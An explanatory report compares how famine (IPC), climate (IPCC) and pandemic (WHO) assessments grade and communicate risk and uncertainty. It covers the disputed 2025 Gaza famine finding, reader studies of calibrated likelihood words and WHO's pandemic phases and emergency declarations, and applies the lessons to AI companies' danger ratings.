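In all four areas, at least 20% of households were in Catastrophe, but only Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, also had malnutrition at the famine level. The analysts had rated the governorate "at least" Emergency because they could not reach a conclusion about deaths. The committee reviewed the evidence on deaths and decided that the governorate was in Famine. It also projected that famine would spread to Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis by the end of September.

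North Gaza had the largest share of starving households, and the committee thought conditions there were similar to or worse than those in Gaza Governorate. North Gaza still received no classification, because the committee had too little evidence about the people who remained there to recommend one.

The report's opening highlights said that the committee had "determined" that famine was occurring, but did not mention the evidence grade. Readers had to reach the table of results to learn that the evidence was "reasonable". The famine scale includes the grade in the name of a finding, but that does not help if people shorten the name.

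Israel objected at once, and on 11 September COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a longer critique, *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), which disputed the evidence for all three thresholds. COGAT is the Israeli defence body that controls the entry of aid into Gaza, so it was disputing a finding about the effects of its own decisions.

#### Malnutrition

Nobody had a recent weight-for-height survey of Gaza's children. Aid organizations had planned a household survey during the ceasefire of early 2025, but fighting resumed before they could carry it out. The committee therefore relied on arm measurements and the 15% cut-off.

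Some critics accused IPC of lowering its standard for Gaza. IPC told The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, that this was "completely false" and that it had accepted the arm measure for famine since 2019. The published manuals support IPC's account. According to World Peace Foundation's *How Many People Have Died of Famine in Gaza?*, analysts had also used the arm measure to classify famine in South Sudan and Sudan.

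It is harder to say whether 15% was the right cut-off for Gaza. It should correspond to 30% by weight for height, and whether it does depends on how many more children are identified by weight for height than by arm measurement. In nine surveys from the Middle East, the committee found that the median weight-for-height figure was 1.9 times the median arm figure. Dividing 30% by 1.9 gives 15.8%, which is close to the standard cut-off. COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calculated a ratio of about 1.3 from the same data, which would put the cut-off at about 23%.

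*Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (IPC Famine Review Committee, December 2025) acknowledges that several reasonable ways of calculating the ratio give somewhat different answers, but it stands by 1.9. It adds that the committee had used the 15% line in every review of Gaza since March 2024, and that four out of five reviews had not found malnutrition at the famine level. This is good evidence that the committee did not choose the line to get a particular result in August, but it does not show that 15% by arm measurement is equivalent to 30% by weight in Gaza. Only a survey that measured the same children both ways could settle that.

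COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also objected that many of the measurements came from hospitals and feeding programmes, where one would expect to find malnourished children. The committee accepted that this could push the figure up, but it thought other biases were stronger and that, on balance, the data understated the problem. It argued that health workers were mostly looking for new cases and left out children already in treatment, and that children in feeding programmes were getting food that others were not. Both accounts are plausible, and neither side could measure the size of the biases it described.

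The most damaging criticism was about transparency. The tables at the back of the August report did not match the charts in the main text. According to COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the committee admitted on 30 August that it had used a different dataset, received on 12 August and not published with the report. The figures that aid agencies had published for all of July covered more than 15,700 children and put malnutrition at 12.2%, below the cut-off.

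The committee had asked for the data in half-months because a monthly average can hide a steep rise. The Israeli authors replied that neither half of July passed 15% in the published figures. In December, the committee explained that the database changed almost daily as late records came in, and that the differences had not significantly affected its results. That may well be true, but readers had the wrong tables for at least a week after the committee announced a famine, even though IPC promises in its manual that anyone should be able to see the data behind a finding.

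#### Hunger and deaths

Two surveys of food shortage in July gave results of 36% and 12%, on either side of the 20% threshold. COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accused the committee of relying on the higher result without good reason, although the committee's annex had treated both as equally reliable. They also argued that the committee had ignored a sharp fall in food prices from late July as more aid came in. The committee later agreed that supplies began to increase in early August, but maintained that famine conditions had existed over the period as a whole.

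The evidence on deaths was the weakest part of the case. Israel calculated that a famine in Gaza City alone should have killed 100 to 200 people a day. Figures from Gaza's health ministry were almost a hundred times lower and were not rising. An undercount of that size would be remarkable, even though an official count in a war zone will miss many deaths, especially those of people who die at home from infections they would have survived if well fed.

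According to the World Peace Foundation, FEWS NET argued that the death rate in northern Gaza had likely reached the famine threshold, based on how death rates had changed in earlier famines once malnutrition passed its own threshold. The lower evidence grade allows this kind of inference, but it makes the third threshold, deaths, depend on the second, malnutrition. If the arm measurements overstated malnutrition, the estimate of deaths was also too high, and the finding had less independent support than three thresholds would suggest. The committee's December statement discussed the malnutrition data at length but did not answer the argument about deaths.

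So the finding met the published rules for reasonable evidence if one accepts the committee's dataset and its judgement about deaths, but it would not have met the rules for solid evidence. Israel's critique shows that the case was weaker than the report's highlights implied, but it does not show that there was no famine. The critique cites no representative survey either.

#### What happened to the finding

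On 19 December 2025, after a ceasefire, the IPC published a new analysis that no longer placed any part of Gaza in Famine, though the committee warned that the risk persisted. De Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey's *Rethinking current famine classification* describes this as a retraction of the August declaration. That seems to be a mistake, because on the same day the committee reaffirmed that famine had existed in Gaza Governorate from July to mid-August and said that all its classifications since December 2023 stood as published. Each phase applies to a stated period, so a later, lower phase does not cancel an earlier one. PreventionWeb's *2026 Global report on food crises* still lists famine in parts of Gaza and Sudan in 2025.

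If famine researchers can read a change of level as a withdrawal of the earlier rating, other readers probably will too. An AI company that lowered a model's rating after adding safeguards or running new tests would have the same problem and would need to say whether the danger had changed or the first rating had been wrong.

### Do analysts exaggerate?

Israel's complaint was an extreme version of a common suspicion that the famine scale overstates hunger. Erin Lentz, Hope Michelson, Kathy Baylis and Chungmann Kim interviewed people at about 20 humanitarian organizations for a 2025 study in *Nature Food* and found that users of the scale tend to share this suspicion. The IPC had asked the researchers in 2021 to evaluate its system, according to the University of Illinois.

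The researchers looked for a pattern in the assessments themselves rather than checking them against what happened next, because aid can make a correct warning look false. An area enters Crisis (Phase 3) when at least 20% of its people are in that phase or worse, and this can affect how much aid it gets. If analysts simply followed the evidence, there should be no particular reason for areas to cluster just above or just below 20%. If many areas come out at 19% and very few at 20% or 21%, somebody has probably been lowering the figures.

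UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* reports on a study of nearly 10,000 assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023, covering 917 million people, many of whom were assessed more than once. The researchers found that assessments clearly bunched just below the 20% line. The bunching was worse where the indicators contradicted one another, so the analysts seem to have chosen the more cautious reading when they were unsure. Baylis suggested that the analysts undercount because they worry about being accused of exaggerating.

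The researchers also made their own estimate from the same indicators. They put 293.1 million people in Crisis or worse, compared with 226.9 million in IPC's assessments. The difference of 66.2 million is more than one in five of the people who may have needed urgent help.

The bunching is more convincing than the total of 293 million. The total depends on how the researchers chose to combine indicators that disagree, and local analysts sometimes have good reasons to discount an alarming number, as they did in Tete. Local knowledge could explain why some areas came out lower, but it is unlikely to explain why so many came out just under 20%.

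The study concerns the threshold for Crisis. Famine classifications go through a separate review, so the study does not show that analysts miss famines. It does suggest that a group working by consensus under public criticism will tend towards missed alarms. Having many assessments and a single published threshold also let outsiders detect a bias that no individual report would have revealed. Nobody can yet run this check on AI companies, because they have published too few ratings and each uses its own thresholds.

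### Should famine depend on a death rate?

De Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey think Gaza shows that the scale depends too heavily on deaths. Israel, by contrast, complained that the committee found a famine there without enough evidence of deaths.

Part of their argument is that if a declaration has to wait for the death rate, it comes after people have died who could have been saved. In the occupied western Netherlands in late 1944, food rations fell below 1,500 kilocalories a day three months before deaths began to rise, and they find a similar lag in most historical famines. IPC does not really dispute this argument, and its manual describes action after a famine classification as, in effect, a late response.

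They also argue that a single death rate suits some populations badly. The IPC designed its threshold of 2 deaths per 10,000 people a day for rural Africa. In rural Somalia or South Sudan, deaths would have to rise six- or sevenfold from their normal level to reach it. Gaza had a younger and healthier population before the war, with a normal rate below 0.1, so deaths there would have to rise more than twentyfold. Even the Dutch famine might not have met the threshold for children under five, which is 4 per 10,000 a day. Deaths among those aged one to four rose sevenfold, but only to 0.5.

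If it takes a far greater collapse to push Gaza's death rate to 2 per 10,000, then experience from poorer countries is a less reliable guide to when Gaza would reach that rate. The argument that the threshold is wrong for Gaza therefore also weakens the August finding's inference that Gaza had passed it.

In *The blind spots in famine metrics* (Wageningen University & Research, 2026), de Zwarte argues that mortality figures look objective but are crude measures. Another objection is political, because a government has a reason to keep survey teams out if anything short of all three thresholds counts as "not famine". As an alternative, de Zwarte and colleagues want analysts to routinely collect earlier signs of famine. Babies whose mothers went hungry in the last three months of pregnancy during the Dutch famine were about 300 grams lighter at birth. Birth weight might therefore give a warning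 before deaths rise, at least where hospitals still work and keep records.

There are still good reasons to keep a fixed death rate. IPC's main argument for common cut-offs is that governments and donors need to compare places with each other and over time. If IPC replaced the threshold with a sevenfold rise in the death rate, Gaza would reach the famine level at 0.7 deaths per 10,000 a day, which the current table places in Crisis, while a Somali district would need about three times as many deaths per head for the same label. People deciding where to send a limited supply of food could reasonably object. A death rate is also harder to dispute than a measure of diet, when somebody has managed to collect it.

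IPC makes some allowance for local conditions in Emergency, the phase below Famine, where the death rate can be either 1 to 2 per 10,000 people a day or more than double the usual rate for the area. Only Famine requires the absolute number. The mortality threshold is therefore a reasonably good test of whether a famine has occurred, but a bad signal for when to start helping. IPC tells its users to act before that point, since Emergency already calls for urgent action to save lives and analysts can project a famine before the deaths occur.

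## What do the climate panel's words for likelihood and confidence mean, and do readers understand them?

Analysts who find a famine can grade their evidence as solid or reasonable. The climate panel uses a larger vocabulary, called calibrated language, with one set of words for likelihood and another for confidence. In experiments, most readers misjudged the likelihood words, but they did somewhat better when the corresponding numbers appeared beside them.

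A mistake in one of the panel's 2007 reports helped bring about the current rules. The report put a very high likelihood on Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035, without sound evidence. The panel expressed regret in January 2010, and the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, then reviewed the panel's procedures. The reviewers found that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements that had little support or were too vague to disprove. Mastrandrea and colleagues took up the review's main recommendations on uncertainty in their guidance note later that year.

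### The two scales

Likelihood is a probability put into words.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors can also use a few extra terms, such as "more likely than not" for anything above 50%. They can base the probability on statistics, computer models or expert judgement. The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". An author who writes "likely" usually means that the evidence does not support "very likely", but a reader using only the table cannot rule out a probability of 95%. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a precise range, such as 90–95%, when authors know enough to give one. They also warn against using "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know".

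Confidence describes how well the evidence supports a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five levels, from very low to very high. Better evidence and closer agreement should raise the level, but there is no formula, and two teams could reasonably choose different levels for the same ratings. Authors must explain their choice in the chapter so that readers can trace it back to the studies.

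A coin toss shows why likelihood and confidence need separate scales. The probability of heads with an ordinary coin is 50%, and the evidence for this is overwhelming. Someone handed a badly bent coin might also say 50%, for lack of a better number, but a few dozen tosses could easily move the estimate to 30% or 80%. Both coins are given the same likelihood, but with very different confidence. "High confidence" therefore does not mean a probability of 80%, and Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to treat it as a probability.

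### How authors choose

The panel's authors choose their words according to how much they know. If they cannot measure something, or barely understand the process behind it, they report only their ratings for evidence and agreement. If they know the direction of a change but not its size, they give a level of confidence where they can. They use likelihood once they can put a range or a probability on the outcome. When they give the probability of an event, they do not have to state their confidence, because it should already be high.

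The panel's 2021 report on the physical science, part of its latest completed assessment, used both scales to describe the future of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. The panel judged that the circulation was very likely to weaken this century under every emissions scenario, but had low confidence in how much. It had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. It gave no probability for a collapse, but said that one would very likely cause abrupt shifts in regional weather and rainfall.

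This follows the advice to judge a cause and its effects separately. Authors can be sure of what a collapse would do without knowing how probable it is. In 2007, the panel called a large, abrupt change in the circulation this century "very unlikely", or less than 10% probable. The 2021 report gave no number, presumably because its authors trusted the models less on this point. Many of those models leave out meltwater from Greenland. Readers comparing the two reports can't tell whether the danger grew, because "medium confidence" has no equivalent on the likelihood scale.

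### What readers make of the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested how people read the likelihood terms. They showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability that the report's authors intended. One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the official table with a click. A third group saw the official range of numbers beside each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

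| Term | Official range | Median estimate, words only in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers beside the words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

The median for "very likely" was only 4 percentage points below the official range, but a quarter of participants put it under 70%. The median for "very unlikely" was 23 points above the official range and no different from the median for "unlikely", so the word "very" had no visible effect. Access to the table barely helped. When volunteers gave the lowest and highest values that "very likely" could mean, only 6% of those with the table stayed within the official range, compared with 3% of those without it. Putting numbers beside the words reduced the share of best estimates outside the official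 ranges from 53% to 41%.

Awkward wording in some of the sentences might have exaggerated the problem. The researchers had rewritten four of them to get enough examples of "unlikely", and in one, it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. However, Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, and a much larger study in 2014 gave similar results.

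*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes that study, which collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Half of the test used the panel's existing format, with the table available, and the other half put the ranges beside the words. The new format raised the share of estimates within the official range from 19% to 37% for "very likely" and from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely". The gains were smaller for "likely" (38% to 48%) and "unlikely" (37% to 43%). According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news article on the study, the overall share rose from 27% to 40%.

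In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, underestimating the chance of probable outcomes and overestimating that of improbable ones. Language also matters. *Lost in translation?* found that British readers' interpretations differed somewhat from the official meanings and Chinese readers' differed much more.

Some participants who answered 80% just after reading "greater than 90%" may have been giving their own view of the climate rather than the panel's. FERN reported that one of the researchers thought people let their opinions affect how they read the statements. If so, the low scores partly measure disagreement, and fewer people misunderstood than the scores suggest. This doesn't weaken the case for printing the numbers, because the researchers assigned people to the two formats at random, so doubters should have been equally common in both.

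Budescu also suggests moving the boundaries to match ordinary usage, so that "likely" might cover 60–85%, and letting authors narrow a range when they know more. In a reanalysis of British and Australian answers, boundaries based on how Americans use the words matched about 40% of estimates, compared with 26% for the panel's own. But moving the boundaries would give "very likely" a different meaning in new reports than in older ones, a problem that printing the numbers avoids.

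Verma, Howgego and Padma quoted two of the panel's authors, who reacted differently to the advice. Shreekant Gupta thought the panel should consider the study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no reason for change, saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the current terms and none had raised a serious objection. The lack of objections is weak evidence of understanding, because people who misread a familiar word have no reason to object to it. Government delegates are also better informed than the public and make up a small part of the readership.

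### Mixed scales

Authors sometimes misapply the vocabulary too, writing "likely (medium confidence)" although the guidance allows a probability only when confidence is high. A reader could take this to mean a probability of at least 66% based on patchy evidence, or a probability a little lower than plain "likely". Kause and colleagues (2022) surveyed experts who had written for the panel, and even they gave wider probability ranges for the same term when it came with medium rather than high confidence.

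Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* examined three special reports that the panel published after its fifth assessment and found that report authors were still unsure how the likelihood and confidence scales differed. Miersch and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, add that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement that nobody else could replicate. They want report authors to base these statements on systematic reviews, which search for and grade all the relevant studies by a stated method.

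A single scale would be simpler, but it would not distinguish the ordinary coin from the bent one. The confusion seems a better reason to tighten the rules for combining the scales than to drop one of them.

### Lost extremes and "least drama"

A more serious complaint is that the panel's method hides severe but improbable outcomes. A "likely" range can leave out up to a third of the probability, and the reader doesn't learn how bad the outcomes outside it could be. The worst outcomes are also often the least studied, so findings about them tend to be rated low confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell the panel's authors to present low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern.

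The standard example is the panel's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The panel stated that these figures excluded any future rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets, because it thought the science could not yet support an estimate. Readers can miss a caveat like this more easily than the figures themselves.

The panel has since changed its practice. The 2021 report gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions, but added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres. In the seventh assessment, the report from Working Group I, which covers the physical science, will have a chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and low-likelihood, high-impact events, according to an outline from the IPCC (2026).

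Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued more broadly in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that scientists demand more evidence for dramatic claims than for dull ones, because they value restraint and worry about looking alarmist. They pointed to past projections, including those for sea level, that had turned out too low. Consensus and governments' line-by-line approval of summaries could make this tendency worse, they argued.

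Herrando-Pérez and colleagues (2019) describe the panel's probabilistic language as "remarkably conservative", with an average confidence of only medium. Medium confidence is correct if the evidence is middling, so this average does not establish that the panel understates its findings. Comparing old projections with what happened does test for understatement, and that record is mixed. In 1990, the panel projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued to grow unchecked. Warming was slower over the following decades, partly because greenhouse gases built up less than the panel had assumed. The Himalayan mistake was also an overstatement.

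The evidence for understatement is therefore fairly good for sea level and weaker for climate science in general. But the mechanism is believable, and the famine assessments that bunched just below the 20% line suggest that it is not limited to climate scientists. Readers also take "very likely" to mean less than it does.

### The seventh assessment

The panel appears to be using the 2010 guidance for its seventh assessment too. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), written for a workshop in February 2026, still cites the guidance as the basis for confidence statements. Jim Skea chairs the panel, but the panel has not endorsed the background material. According to the IPCC, outside experts had until 2 October 2026 to review the first draft of the physical science report, so any change in vocabulary would now come partway through the writing.

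Skea and colleagues suggest borrowing from GRADE, a system that medical researchers use to rate evidence. They use it to check for bias, inconsistent or imprecise results, unpublished studies, and "indirectness", meaning that a study measured something other than what the decision depends on. Indirectness would be a useful category for evidence about AI, because a tester may have to infer what a model could do to a real company from what it did to a simulated one.

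### How AI assessments express uncertainty

The closest AI counterpart to the climate panel is the United Nations' new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first findings in July 2026. Its *Preliminary Report* warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel's next annual report is due to inform a global meeting in May 2027.

The opening summary of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* uses "likely" and "plausible" without percentages. It says AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030. All three may well be plausible, but a government planning for 2030 would want to know whether Bengio and colleagues put dramatic acceleration at 5% or 40%. The 2026 edition also draws on work by professional forecasters to offer more specific scenarios, which partly answers that question.

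At least one official body, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives likelihood words fixed meanings when it writes about AI. It uses a "probability yardstick" that it shares with British intelligence analysts. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), it judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, which on the yardstick means a probability of at least 95%. But the yardstick defines "likely" as 55–75%, while the climate panel defines it as 66–100%. An outcome with a probability of 60% is "likely" on the yardstick but "about as likely as not" on the panel's scale, so an author who borrows a word from either also has to state the probability it stands for.

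AI companies' reports use such words more loosely. OpenAI defines its Critical level in writing, but not the phrases it used in August 2026 to describe how sure it was that Astra had reached that level. In a pilot report in October 2025, Anthropic judged the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage to be very low but not completely negligible. Readers might take that to mean a chance of one in 50 or one in a million.

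The climate panel's table would not help much in rating AI danger. Its lowest category covers everything from 0 to 1%, which is fine for rainfall but too coarse for catastrophes. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people means 10,000 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance means one. A scale for AI would need more categories at the bottom, or numerical probabilities, if anyone could estimate probabilities that small.

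### What "cannot rule out" leaves open

The most common phrase in AI companies' warnings is probably "cannot rule out". Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI used the same phrase about Astra.

Ruling something out means judging its probability too low to matter. "Cannot rule out" therefore sets a minimum probability, usually unstated, but no maximum. If a company would rule out anything below 1%, the phrase fits every probability from 1% to 100%. The phrase also fits when a company has no idea of the probability because it has barely tested its model.

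Suppose a company worries that a model might be able to break into well-defended computer systems. Budescu and colleagues advise authors to describe an event precisely before giving its probability, so the company first publishes a list of systems and sets the danger threshold at breaking into more than half of them without human help. It then tests the model on 19 systems picked at random from the list.

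Suppose also that, before the tests, the company considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally probable. If the model breaks into *k* of the 19 systems, then, for a long list, the probability that it is over the threshold is

P(at most *k* heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin).

Five successes give a probability of about 2%, and ten give about 59%. With no tests, the same method gives 50%, which reflects only the starting assumption. This is why Mastrandrea and colleagues do not let authors use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

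Three invented companies might then report as follows:

| Company | Evidence | Calibrated statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 successes in 19 tests; two outside teams got similar results | Very unlikely (about 2%), high confidence |
| B | 10 successes in 19 tests; two outside teams got similar results | About as likely as not (about 59%), high confidence |
| C | No tests on the listed systems; experts disagree | Limited evidence, low agreement; no probability |

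All three companies could truthfully say they "cannot rule out" the danger, but they should not all do the same thing next. If a missed alarm is again nine times as bad as a false one, company B should declare and company A, whose 2% is below the 10% cut-off, should not. Company C needs to run tests, and should probably take precautions until it has the results.

"We cannot rule it out" is a poor description of a danger, but it is a reasonable way to explain a precaution. If a company has promised to add safeguards unless it can show that a model is below a threshold, it needs to report when it cannot show this. Outsiders also learn something from the phrase if the company was able to rule out the same danger for its previous model.

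Climate scientists also say that they cannot rule out an outcome, but they attach more information. In its 2021 report, the panel wrote that it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres, because of deep uncertainty about how ice sheets behave. It gave the date and the emissions scenario, labelled the figure "low confidence", and included the likely range for comparison. A coastal engineer could use this statement even though it gave no probability.

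A company a few days into its tests could write something similar. With invented numbers, it might read:

> It is more likely than not (50–80%) that this model can break into more than half of the systems on our published list without human help. We have low confidence in this estimate. The evidence is limited because we have tried only three of the systems. The model broke into two of them. Four of the six outside experts we asked expect it to break into more than half of the list. We will test 16 more systems by 1 March.

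This breaks the climate panel's rule against giving a probability when confidence is low. The rule suits authors who spend years on an assessment and can leave a question open until the next one. A company has to decide within days whether to continue training a model, and it will act on some estimate of the probability whether or not it publishes one. Stating a wide range and admitting that there is little evidence lets others check that estimate against the next 16 tests.

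## Why did the World Health Organization drop its numbered pandemic phases, and what replaced them?

WHO dropped its six numbered pandemic phases after 2009, when it announced the top phase for an influenza virus that made most patients only mildly ill. The phases measured how far a new virus had spread, but many people read them as a measure of how deadly it was. In 2013, WHO replaced them with four looser phases for influenza. Its main alarm for every kind of outbreak is now the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which had existed alongside the phases since 2007. Since September 2025, WHO has also had a level above the PHEIC.

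### Six phases of spread

WHO published the last version of the six phases in April 2009. They applied only to influenza.

| Phase | What the virus has done |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | No influenza virus circulating in animals is known to have infected people |
| 2 | An animal virus has infected people |
| 3 | It has caused scattered cases or small clusters, but does not spread well enough between people to sustain an outbreak |
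| 4 | It spreads between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community |
| 5 | It has caused sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region |
| 6 | It has also caused them in at least one country in another WHO region |

The phases in the table do not depend on how ill people become. The H5N1 strain of bird flu had by then killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it stood at Phase 3 because it rarely passed from one person to another. A new influenza virus that spread worldwide would have reached Phase 6 even if it caused only sore throats.

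WHO had a practical reason to rely on geography. Laboratories can find out within weeks where a virus is spreading, but early estimates of its deadliness are often badly wrong, partly because doctors notice the sickest patients first. In May 2009, Christophe Fraser and colleagues estimated from Mexican data that the new H1N1 influenza virus killed about 0.4% of the people it made ill. Later that year, Liam Donaldson and colleagues put the figure for England at 0.026%, about one-fifteenth as high.

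### The H1N1 pandemic of 2009

Mexico and the United States reported the new virus in April 2009. On 25 April, WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared the first PHEIC. WHO moved to Phase 4 on 27 April and to Phase 5 two days later.

It then stayed at Phase 5 for six weeks. In May, several governments, including Britain's, urged WHO to consider severity before raising the phase again, although the published definition of Phase 6 did not include it. On 11 June, with nearly 30,000 laboratory-confirmed cases in 74 countries, Chan announced Phase 6. She also described the pandemic as moderate in severity and said that most patients recovered fully without treatment, but the phase number in the headlines did not include that assessment.

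A WHO web page made the confusion worse. Until early May 2009, it described influenza pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO then removed the phrase, and critics accused it of changing the definition so that it could declare a pandemic. The formal phases had not required large numbers of deaths even before the edit, but readers who had relied on the web page could reasonably feel misled.

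The illness was mild on average, but Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the pandemic killed about 284,500 people in its first year, around 80% of them under 65. Seasonal influenza, by contrast, mostly kills older people. A single severity grade would have had to combine a low risk for most patients with an unusually high number of deaths among younger people.

Money made the dispute much more bitter. Before the pandemic, several European governments had agreed to buy vaccine if a pandemic occurred, and some of these contracts, including Britain's, took effect when WHO announced Phase 6. The announcement was based on where the virus was spreading, but it committed governments to purchases whose value depended largely on how dangerous the virus was. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than one in ten of its people.

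In June 2010, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter published an investigation, *WHO and the Pandemic Flu "Conspiracies"*, in the medical journal *BMJ*. They reported that experts who helped write WHO's 2004 advice on pandemic drugs and vaccines had done paid work for companies that made them. WHO had not published these interests with the advice. It was also keeping secret the names of the members of the emergency committee that advised Chan in 2009, to shield them from pressure. The same month, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of a lack of transparency.

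Chan had already asked a committee of outside experts, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, to review how WHO and the *International Health Regulations* had performed. Its report, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's decisions. But it criticized WHO for making the phases needlessly complex, having no consistent way to describe severity, and keeping its advisers' names secret. It recommended simpler phases, better measures of severity, and disclosure of advisers' names and interests, and warned that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

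A sceptic might discount the Fineberg committee's verdict because WHO's own Director-General had convened it, but the dates also count against the charge that WHO acted for vaccine makers. An agency working for them would have had little reason to wait six weeks at Phase 5, especially as Australia already seemed to have the sustained spread that Phase 6 required. The payments that Cohen and Carter documented mainly concerned advice from 2004, not the June 2009 decision. The secrecy was the more damaging mistake, because while it lasted nobody outside WHO could check whether the Emergency Committee's members had conflicts of their own.

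### Looser phases

In 2013, WHO introduced four phases for influenza: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. WHO moves between them based on its overall judgement of global risk, not on how many countries and regions are affected. It also told governments to base their actions on their own assessments of national risk. A country with few cases would no longer have to follow a worst-case plan just because a virus was spreading on another continent.

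This dealt with the most obvious fault of the old phases but made the new ones less precise. Outsiders could use a map and a list of outbreaks to check whether a virus had met the definition of Phase 6, but they can't check a general judgement about risk in the same way. The new phases have also attracted far less attention than the old ones did.

### How WHO declares a PHEIC

The three legal conditions for a PHEIC are an extraordinary event, a risk to other countries and a possible need for a coordinated response. None of them sets a minimum number of cases, deaths or countries. Villarreal points out in *Pandemic*, a 2021 essay on the law, that a PHEIC concerns what an outbreak may do, while "pandemic" describes spread that has already happened. WHO can therefore declare a PHEIC before a disease has crossed any border.

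The process usually starts when a country reports an unusual event, which it must do within 24 hours of assessing it. If the Director-General thinks the event might qualify, he or she calls an emergency committee of outside experts. The affected country should nominate at least one of them and may present its case. The committee meets in private and advises the Director-General, who then decides. WHO then issues temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless it renews them.

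The Director-General almost always follows the committee's advice. The exception came in July 2022, when Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared a PHEIC over mpox although nine members opposed it and six were in favour.

*Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Nannini and Burci, 2024) describes WHO's non-binding recommendations as technical advice that also serves as a benchmark for national measures. A government may go further, such as by refusing entry to travellers, but if its measures seriously disrupt traffic, it must explain them to WHO within 48 hours. The Regulations provide no system for monitoring whether countries follow the advice, and WHO's annual report doesn't show what each country did.

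On 30 January 2020, WHO declared a PHEIC over COVID-19 and did not recommend travel restrictions. The next day, the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China.

### An uneven record

WHO's declarations since 2009 include the following.

| Emergency | Date declared | How the decision came about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | Before WHO moved to Phase 4 |
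| Polio | 5 May 2014 | After the virus crossed borders again, threatening its eradication |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | More than four months after the outbreak became public |
| Birth defects linked to Zika | 1 February 2016 | While scientists were still investigating the link |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo | 17 July 2019 | At the committee's fourth meeting |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | A week after the committee split |
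| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | Against the view of most of the committee |
| Mpox, new upsurge | 14 August 2024 | A day after Africa's own health agency |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | Before the committee met |

In the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the main failure came before the committee met. Guinea's outbreak became public in March, but the committee did not meet until August. Ebola had killed more than 900 people by then, and the total eventually passed 11,000. Villarreal notes that the process cannot continue unless the Director-General calls a meeting. The Associated Press reported in 2015 that senior WHO officials had discussed an emergency declaration in June 2014 but worried that it could anger the affected countries and hurt their economies.

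For *An Analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (2020), Lucia Mullen, Christina Potter and colleagues read 66 committee statements about nine outbreaks and recorded which of the three legal conditions each statement relied on. The committees often interpreted the conditions vaguely and inconsistently, and many statements did not explain which conditions the outbreak had met. The private discussions may have been more rigorous, but Mullen and colleagues could study only what the committees published, which is also all a government has when deciding whether to trust the advice.

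The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 shows the problem. In April 2019, the committee acknowledged a high risk of regional spread but advised against a PHEIC, partly because it saw "no added benefit" in declaring one. In June, it again advised against a declaration, even though infected people had crossed into Uganda. It changed its advice in July, after a case in Goma, a Congolese city and transport hub on the Rwandan border. Villarreal calls the committee's use of benefit as a criterion a questionable reading of the law, since the definition of a PHEIC concerns the risk to other countries and doesn't mention benefit.

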